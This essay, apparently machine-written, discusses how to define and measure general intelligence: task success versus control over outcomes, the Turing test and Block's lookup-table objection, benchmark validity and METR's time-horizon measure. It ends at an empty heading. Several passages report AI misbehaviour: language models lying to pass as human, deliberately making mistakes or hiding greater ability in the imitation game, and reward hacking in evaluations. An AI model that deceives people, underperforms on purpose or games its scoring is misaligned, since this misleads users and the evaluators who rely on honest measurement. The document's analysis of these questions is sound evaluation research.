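# Defining and measuring general intelligence: success at tasks and control over outcomes

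## What a definition of intelligence has to do, and how success and control come apart

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of problem, as opposed to skill at one. In the 1920s, psychologists were already arguing about what it is. V. A. C. Henmon identified intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. Two years later, Edwin Boring identified it with whatever intelligence tests measure. Computer scientists now have a similar argument, because many of them hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but they don't agree on what would count. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) surveys the rival accounts and compares the term to a Rorschach test. For some researchers, a machine is generally intelligent if it performs as well as people over a broad range of tasks. Others require it to learn new skills quickly, or to pass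 for a person in conversation. Most of these accounts are about success at tasks. Another is about control over outcomes, and on that account a machine is intelligent to the extent that what happens in the world depends on what it is aiming at.

Success at tasks and control over outcomes usually go together, but not always. A strong chess player wins most of her games, and would lose most of them if she tried to lose. But a stone can outscore an agent that can steer toward a chosen outcome if the test happens to reward what a stone does anyway, such as staying still.

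### Agents, environments and bits

An agent is a system that observes and acts. Its environment is everything its actions affect, and its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write the policy as a function that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. They write the environment as a function that takes the same history and returns a probability for each thing the agent might observe next. Neither function describes how the agent or the environment works inside.

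Their example is a game with two coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will land and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess "one" every round, which wins half the time. A more elaborate policy would count heads and change the guess if the coins looked biased, but it wins no more often with fair coins. The two policies would perform differently only with biased coins.

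An outcome is the part of the final state that people care about, such as the final score of a game or the condition of a room. An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts at a set of tasks in which it reaches the tester's goal. A baseline is the set of outcomes that someone assumes would occur without the agent.

The bit is the unit of information. Singling out one of eight equally likely rooms takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. An outcome that had a 93% chance of happening anyway carries about 0.1 bits, and one that had a 1% chance carries about 6.6.

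### Definitions, measures and tests

A definition of intelligence states what intelligence is, a measure assigns it a number, and a test is a procedure for estimating that number. These are easy to distinguish for temperature, where the definition refers to the motion of molecules, the measure is in degrees, and the test is reading a thermometer. People often confuse the three when discussing intelligence, and Boring deliberately combined them by defining intelligence as what intelligence tests test.

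Legg and Hutter argue against defining intelligence by a test. Their own definition depends on a quantity that no computer can calculate, which they do not consider a fault. They compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical checks, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed every check, and it would be random by definition. They think it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that any test will fall short of it.

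The drawback of this approach is that someone must then show that a given test is relevant to the thing defined. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity for a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability in question can solve its tasks and agents without it can't. It has outcome validity if a positive score indicates that the task was really completed. They assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

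### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the problem of choosing between definitions of a vague word when he worked on "probability". He proposed a method called explication, which replaces the everyday concept with an exact one and judges the replacement by how satisfactory it is, because no fact would make it simply right or wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's four criteria for a satisfactory replacement to intelligence.

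The new concept should be similar to the old one. Running speed would not qualify, even though it is easy to measure, because nobody uses "intelligence" to mean that. The two concepts can still differ somewhat. Zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales and seals, and the narrower concept served them better. The new concept should also be exact. "The ability to learn well" is not exact enough, nor is any definition that relies on the word "memory", which means different things for people and computers. The concept should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful in stating general laws. Chen checks for this by asking whether researchers have the resources to test the definition and whether better results in the test go with better results outside it. Finally, the concept should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

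IQ scores are a good test of the method. As a definition of intelligence, they are exact enough, and in people they have been very fruitful, because they correlate with academic achievement. They do less well on similarity to the ordinary concept. Infants and animals cannot sit the test, so they would have no intelligence under this definition, and average scores have risen by 5 to 25 points a generation, too large a rise for many scholars to accept as a real gain in intelligence. For machines, the definition is not fruitful either, because developers can build a system that only answers IQ questions. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and to benefit from the predictions. Chen calls this definition exact because it resembles human prediction, but that seems to count similarity a second time.

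The most useful part of Carnap's discussion may be his analysis of "probability". Scholars had been attacking one another's definitions for years, but Carnap found that they were trying to define two different things: the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, and the long-run frequency of an event. Neither could replace the other, and he held that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may have the same problem, with success and control among the different things people are trying to define.

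### Intelligence as a disposition

Both ideas must allow an intelligent agent to remain intelligent while it is asleep. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. The standard example of a disposition is fragility. A fragile glass shows its fragility by breaking, but only in certain circumstances, such as when something strikes it. Typically, it is also true that the glass would break if someone dropped it. All this holds even if the glass sits in a cupboard for fifty years. Likewise, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems that nobody has yet set her.

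Barack and Jaegle add that a system must have some potential to do a task before it can do it badly. A rock has no potential to play tennis, so it doesn't count as an extremely bad player. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. Under its definition, a model has a capability if its average performance stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if the right prompt or a small change to the model's internal workings can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it.

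Barack and Jaegle think intelligence is a property of an agent together with its context, much as lighting a bulb takes a battery, a wire and a socket together. Bennett makes a similar point about software, which succeeds or fails only through a particular body in a particular environment. This seems right, since a success rate depends on both the agent and the setting. But a tester can still compare agents by holding the setting fixed and changing the agent, whereas Barack and Jaegle draw the much stronger conclusion that the intelligence of different agents cannot be compared.

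### Two counterfactual questions

If intelligence is a disposition, evidence about it has to include evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Chen notes that in everyday praise, people call someone intelligent because something bad would have happened if he hadn't done what he did. But "otherwise" can mean at least two things.

The difference an agent makes can mean the gap between outcomes with the agent present and outcomes in the same situation without it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* contains an early formal version called "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. It measures how much the value of the whole system would change if one component had never existed.

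Counterfactual control is the degree to which the outcome would have changed if the agent had still been present but had aimed at, or done, something else.

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* shows why the difference a system makes to an outcome is a poor guide to what the system is aiming at. Without the cap, the water would probably leave the bottle, so the cap makes a large difference, but it is a rigid object that aims at nothing. The same problem arises with a liver, which is more complicated. Without one, its owner would die and stop earning, but it would be odd to conclude that the liver is working to maximise a bank balance.

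Filan later described an opposite case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Someone is thinking hard and playing Go well. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind the chair, ready to take over if the player vanishes or starts to play badly. If the player vanished, that side would therefore be more likely to win. A test that compares the outcomes with and without the player would conclude that the player is hurting that side's chances, even though the player is plainly trying to win.

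Filan's original story is also a problem for counterfactual control, because a player who tried to lose would play bad moves, Shin would step in, and the side would still win. If Shin instead played only when the chair was empty, the player would have control over the result. A player who aimed to win would usually win and one who aimed to lose would lose, though removing the player would still not harm the side. Filan concludes that a good account of optimisation should look at the algorithm inside the system, and the original story does suggest that no single counterfactual will always identify the aim.

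*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to choose achievable goals that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes some easy cases. Humanity reliably gets the sunrise it wants but does not control it, because the sun rises whether or not anyone acts. A lottery winner does not have control either, because luck is not reliable.

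### Eight rooms

A building has eight rooms. At the start of each trial, a tester names one of them, and the task is to end in that room. Inert objects drift as if the floor sloped, ending in room 1 with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven rooms with probability 0.01. Anything that walks reaches the room it heads for.

The four contestants are a stone, an agent that always walks to room 1, an agent that walks to a random room, and a steering agent. The steering agent goes to the room the tester asked for 80% of the time and otherwise to one of the other seven at random.

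Suppose the tester asks for room 1 in 90% of trials and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the rest. The stone succeeds in 93% of the room 1 trials and 1% of the others:

0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.838

The agent that always walks to room 1 succeeds 90% of the time, because the tester asks for room 1 that often. It does better than the steering agent, which succeeds 80% of the time. The random agent has a one in eight chance of success, whichever room the tester asks for.

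If the tester instead asks for every room equally often, the stone's rate becomes (0.93 + 7 × 0.01) ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The agent that always walks to room 1 also gets 12.5%, while the steering agent still gets 80%.

| | Success, room 1 in 90% of trials | Success, all rooms equally often | Ends in room 3 when the tester asks for room 1 | Ends in room 3 when the tester asks for room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
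| Stone | 83.8% | 12.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Always walks to room 1 | 90% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Steering | 80% | 80% | 2.9% | 80% |

The three scores are all 12.5% because the request has no effect on where the thing ends up. When each of the eight rooms is requested equally often, such a thing's score is the average of its probabilities of ending up in each room. Those probabilities add up to one, so the average is one eighth. When some rooms are requested more often than others, it can score as high as the share of the most common request, which is 90% here. The agent that always walks to room 1 scores higher than the steering agent once room 1 makes up more than 80% of requests, and the stone does so at about 86%.

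The lopsided benchmark can still be useful. If future requests follow the same mix, and all that matters is how often people get the room they ask for, then the agent that always walks to room 1 is the better choice. But the 90% is not a basis for predicting how the agent would do on a different mix.

Testing with requests also misses something, because it gives the same score to the stone and to the agent that always walks to room 1. The agent would have reached room 3 if it had headed there, so it has a great deal of control over where it ends up, even though it ignores the tester. The stone has no control. In the language of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, reaching room 3 is latent in the agent and absent in the stone. Measuring the difference the agent makes gives yet another result, since replacing it with a stone lowers the chance of something ending up in room 1 only from 100% to 93%.

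### Stones in real benchmarks

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests, some of them for an airline. Some of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent ought to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 35%. The retail half of the benchmark suffers less: *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing satisfies 5 of its 115 test tasks.

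Some benchmark designers now publish the stone's score alongside the others. In *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from behavioural experiments, an agent that responds at random averages 31.31 on the composite score, partly because it earns credit for always finishing the experiment. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) goes further and rescales each task so that an uninformative answer scores zero and a perfect one scores one. With even requests and a chance baseline, the steering agent's rescaled score is (0.80 − 0.125) ÷ (1 − 0.125), or 0.77. This corrected success rate equals the agent's sensitivity to the request, which is the rise from 2.9% to 80% in the last row of the table. Rescaling helps less with lopsided requests, because subtracting the same baseline from every agent's score on the same trials cannot change which agent comes first.

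If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, an agent that reads the rules and declines leaves the airline's database in the same state as a program that does nothing. To tell them apart, a tester would have to make the ticket refundable and run both again.

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested whether agents were working out answers or picking them up along the way. They gave three language models the same 135 questions under matched conditions, planting either the correct answer or a wrong answer of the same type and similar length in a source the agent could consult. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted, so success depended considerably on what the source contained. Planting the correct answer also made two of the models harder to compare. One led the other by 5.0 points when neither had a planted source,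 but trailed by 0.6 points when both had access to the correct answer, too small a difference to show which was better. The models were small and the questions came from a single collection, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to stronger agents.

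## Why behaving like a human is a poor test of intelligence

An agent might get the answer key to a benchmark with a fixed list of questions without being able to do the work. The oldest proposed test of machine intelligence has no answer key. A person questions a machine about anything they like, and the machine succeeds if the person takes it for a human. The result is still a success rate, the share of conversations in which the machine reaches that goal. But being mistaken for a human is an odd goal, and success at it is poor evidence of how intelligent the machine is.

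### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

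People often quote a different standard, in which the machine has to fool 30% of interrogators in five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a forecast and was not Turing's criterion. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

Turing liked the game because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, and because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

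Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody needs to worry about it if a machine can nevertheless play the imitation game well. Passing is therefore meant to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still be able to think.

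### Pass rates

Many researchers have tried a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is a person. *Who are you?* describes one with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Players were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games with a bot. This design is weak because an interrogator can call every partner human, or every partner a machine. That isn't possible in a three-party game, where the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human.

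*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The machines were three language models from 2024 and 2025 and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

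Some of the models received only a basic prompt. It told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and it included background information such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Win rate | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
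|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine could win 50% of its games because interrogators can't distinguish it from a person, or because they aren't paying attention. ELIZA serves as a check for inattention. Interrogators chose it as the human in only 23% of the five-minute games, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

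The last column comes from a replication in which 205 new participants had three times as long to talk. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, and both persona models passed again. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, in which judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The Finnish researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance. The result doesn't support this prediction, but 36 games are too few to rule out judges being right 60% of the time.

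The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36% to 73% without adding to the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. In the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the ability to pass as human was latent in the model, and the right prompt brought it out. Bergen similarly concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

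Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

A perfect copy of a person would win half the time, but GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. This is hard to explain if the test measures how closely a machine resembles people. Anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would pick out the machine in 73% of games, so the model is distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might beat another by as much. They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

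Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine could not pass the test with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That doesn't seem to follow. If interrogators judge by style, a machine coached in style can beat uncoached people. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

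### A machine that looks up its replies

Turing held that passing his test is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it isn't, even if the test is as good as anyone could make it.

He begins by improving the test. He removes the human judges, because they may be gullible or may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style. He then defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He says "capacity" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The definition is a generous version of the idea that intelligence is a disposition.

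Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists them all and keeps the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that starts with it and types the second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine picks a conversation that starts with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can reply sensibly in this way for the whole hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

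Block argues that a machine doesn't necessarily get its intelligence from its programmers. If they build in general methods for learning and solving problems, what the machine works out with those methods is its own. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

He rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, and he doesn't require machines to think as people do. If Martians behaved like people but processed information differently, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

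*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. On that view, a behavioural definition of intelligence could still work if it required more than sensible replies.

A more familiar objection is that no such machine could exist. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation contained 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. Suppose the interrogator chose each message from only 100,000 possibilities, far fewer than the 300-character limit allowed. The machine would then need a stored reply for each of 100,000¹¹, or 10⁵⁵, possible conversations, which is about 100,000 times the number of atoms in the Earth.

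The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test on related grounds. He held that no system people could feasibly build would pass a searching conversation by trickery, so passing it would be good evidence of intelligence.

Block could accept all of this, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, the lookup machine would be intelligent, however large it had to be. But a test can be reliable without defining what it tests for, just as a thermometer is reliable without defining temperature. So Block seems right to reject the definition, and Dennett seems right that the test can still provide evidence of intelligence.

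Dennett's defence, however, only applies to tests that question the machine thoroughly. ELIZA just spots keywords and returns stock phrases, yet judges took it for the human instead of a real person in almost a quarter of its five-minute games. The defence also gives little support to ordinary benchmarks, because a lookup table for a hundred fixed questions would fit on a sheet of paper.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies Block's point to benchmarks. A correct answer does not reveal the method behind it, and Roitblat says that inferring general intelligence from a passed benchmark is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is too strict if passing is only meant to be evidence. Passing is stronger evidence when it would be harder to do without general intelligence, so passing an hour of questioning by a determined expert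 is stronger evidence than passing a public list of questions.

### Flying like a seagull

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, has the opposite worry and thinks that almost nothing except a human being could pass the test. He agrees with Turing that anything that passed would be intelligent.

Robert French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they adopt a Seagull Test. They watch a seagull and a candidate on radar screens and certify that the candidate can fly if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should. But helicopters, bats and albatrosses also fail, because the test only detects flight like that of the island's seagulls.

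The equivalent of the radar screen is what French calls a subcognitive question, one whose answer depends on unconscious associations. Before the game, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as hiding places, on a scale from 0 to 10. She then puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. She could also time how quickly the witnesses recognise words. People recognise "butter" more quickly just after seeing "bread", and a machine would have to reproduce thousands of such effects. French thought it could do this only if it had lived in the world as people do. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) repeated the claim for any rigorously administered test.

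Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions by using statistics from a very large collection of text. Language models learn from such collections, and so far the evidence favours Turney. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies Jones and Bergen observed, and they suggest this is because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

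Their interrogators did not give French's test, though. They had not polled anyone beforehand, and they could not have learned much from reaction times, because the software delayed each of the machines' messages according to its length.

The seagull story still applies whether or not French's prediction is right. Even if some machines can pass, others may fail because their intelligence differs from a person's or exceeds it. Jones and Bergen found that verdicts were especially accurate when interrogators chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a test whose upper limit is human intelligence no longer applies to a machine that exceeds it. In the imitation game, such a machine is at a disadvantage unless it hides its greater intelligence.

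Turing could answer that he offered passing the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so failing it doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence. This is a fair reply to French, who says the same about the philosophers on his island. It doesn't answer Block, who disputes that passing is sufficient. It also makes the test unsuitable for comparing two machines, because a low score wouldn't show that a machine is less intelligent.

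### Fooling the judge

A win rate in the imitation game depends on the interrogator and the human witness as well as the machine. With the same persona, LLaMa-3.1 won 45% of its games when the interrogators and witnesses were undergraduates and 65% when they came from Prolific. The undergraduate interrogators may have done better because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about it. *Cultural Competence in Context* notes that judges may do badly because the machine mimics people well or because they judge poorly, and the score alone doesn't show which. Including ELIZA helps a little, but it only shows that the judges could catch a very weak machine.

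The game also requires the machine to lie, while the human witness can be honest. In 19% of the five-minute games, the interrogator asked outright whether the witness was human. A machine that answered truthfully would lose, however capable it was. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it.

A low score can therefore mean either that a machine can't pass as human or that it won't. The same problem arises with the agent that always walks to room 1. The ability to deceive people is still worth measuring, because fraudsters can use it. The imitation game measures that ability quite directly, though we would still learn little from an honest machine's score about what it could do.

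### Human-like and human-level

Much of the trouble comes from confusing human-level performance with human-like behavior. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) calls a system human-level if it performs a task as well as people do, by whatever method, and human-like if it behaves as people do, which includes making similar mistakes, being unsure about the same things and varying as much as people do.

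The eight rooms show how much human-level success and human-like behaviour can differ. Suppose that 80% of the time people reach the room the tester names, and otherwise they misread the sign and end up in the next room along. The steering agent also succeeds 80% of the time, so it is exactly human-level, but when it misses, it goes to any of the other seven rooms. We can measure how human-like an agent is by taking the smaller of the person's and the agent's probabilities of ending in each room and adding these up over the eight rooms, so that identical behaviour scores 100%.

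| | Success | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|
| Never misses | 100% | 80% |
| Steering | 80% | 83% |
| Misses 30% of the time, always into the next room | 70% | 90% |

The agents' order in the last column is the reverse of their order by success. The agent that never enters the wrong room would have to do so one time in five to pass for a person.

Ying and colleagues found that some benchmarks for human-like reasoning don't measure either quality well. They tested 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, on 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a model with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not. For example, the benchmark labels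 the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

Behaving like a human is still a reasonable goal for some purposes. Researchers who use a model to stand in for people in a pilot study need it to make the mistakes people make. Likewise, a model meant to imitate one particular person should make that person's mistakes. *Who are you?* reports that most work on such models checks whether their survey answers or decisions in games match the person's.

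Ying and colleagues add that for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny, the spread of human responses is the only sensible standard. But they think copying human errors may be harmful when proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

They also argue that people work better with a machine that reasons like a person, because they can predict what it will do next. This is a weaker case for human-likeness, because people need the machine to be predictable, and human-likeness is only one way to achieve that. A lift, for example, is highly predictable without resembling a person.

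Comparing a machine's performance with a person's avoids most of the objections to the imitation game, because the machine doesn't have to hide what it can do or pretend to be someone else. Test batteries built on profiles of human abilities make this comparison, as do measures of how fast a machine learns relative to a person. But these tests still compare behaviour, so Block's objection applies to them too.

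### Lookup tables and control

Block extended his argument from conversation to physical actions. A robot with eyes like film cameras can receive only a finite number of different pictures, and so only a finite number of sequences of pictures in a given time. In principle, programmers could list a suitable movement for every sequence. The robot would then act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, so the argument covers what it would have done in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

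The argument therefore applies to any measure that uses behaviour alone, including some measures of control. Imagine a walking machine in the eight rooms with a list that pairs each of eight requests with a room. It reaches the right room every time, and the request alone determines where it ends up. We cannot use its success rate or its sensitivity to requests to distinguish it from an agent that understands the request and plans a route.

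If control is meant to define intelligence in the everyday sense, Block's objection is as serious for control as for success. But if the aim is to measure how far outcomes depend on what someone asks for, the list deserves its high score, because people who have to deal with Block's robot would face the same consequences whether it was thinking or looking things up.

Other measures of control depend on the agent's aim. To apply them, we have to identify an aim inside the agent and change it, which requires more than observing its behaviour. The list of eight lines has no separate part that holds an aim, so giving it a new one means rewriting the lines. Filan concludes from the Go player that a good account of optimisation has to look at the algorithm inside the system, which is similar to Block's conclusion.

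Another of Block's examples shows how measuring control can reveal a lack of skill that a success rate hides. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces on one board and the white pieces on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is certain to score one point from the two games, either from a win and a loss or from two draws. Scoring 50% against grandmasters makes him look like a genius, though he may barely know the rules. But if a tester asked him to win on the first board, he couldn't make that happen by copying moves, because the grandmasters are really playing each other.

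## Success rates on chosen sets of tasks

When developers say that their model is generally intelligent, they can point to benchmark tasks at which it succeeded. But somebody chose those tasks, and the model may do worse on the many others that the claim covers. Similarly, a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other scores 50%, but he would probably lose badly to a third.

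### What a benchmark score estimates

Suppose a company wants to know what share of next year's software faults an AI agent could repair. It tests the agent on 100 faults drawn at random from last year's records, and the agent repairs 60. If the mix of faults is the same in both years, the agent's true success rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The same 60% rate on 1,000 faults would narrow the range to between 57% and 63%.

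These ranges account only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the tasks come from the wrong population, a larger sample doesn't fix that. In the eight-room example, the agent that always walks to room 1 would still score 90% on the lopsided requests after a million trials.

Many benchmark designers write or collect tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, rather than drawing them from a population of tasks. The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that people face at work.

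A score can also overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. Suppose the tester in the building describes each room in words instead of naming it, and 70 of her 100 descriptions have appeared online with their answers. A machine that memorised those answers and guesses at the rest will get about 74 of the 100 right, but only about one in eight new descriptions. In general, a model that has memorised a share *m* of the answers, and succeeds at a share *s* of the other tasks, scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. The score alone doesn't determine *s*, so the tester needs tasks that can't have been in the training data.

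New tasks don't remove the problem entirely, because developers can train a model to do well at a type of question even if it has never seen the answers to the particular questions on the test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that AI labs optimise their models against known benchmarks, while benchmark designers build new ones with the current models in mind. He thinks nothing similar happens when psychologists test people.

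The most direct check on a benchmark is whether its scores predict success elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. The index could still predict which model would do better at Epoch, but a high score doesn't show that a model is good enough to do the job.

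### How METR measures a time horizon

A success rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate is 50%.

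The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

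An AI agent then attempts every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task asked. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of *t* at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

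GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR results quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

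Later models have much longer horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

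METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models now doubles every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

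### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the fitted curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the calculation shows how much shorter tasks have to be if nobody will check the work.

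A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore have finished about two thirds of the tasks at most. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent with six attempts and a reliable way to recognise a success would finish 98% of them. Running the agent again is therefore a limited fix for unreliability. A user who can learn which tasks the agent does well can expect it to be much more reliable on those than its average suggests.

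### How much a time horizon measures

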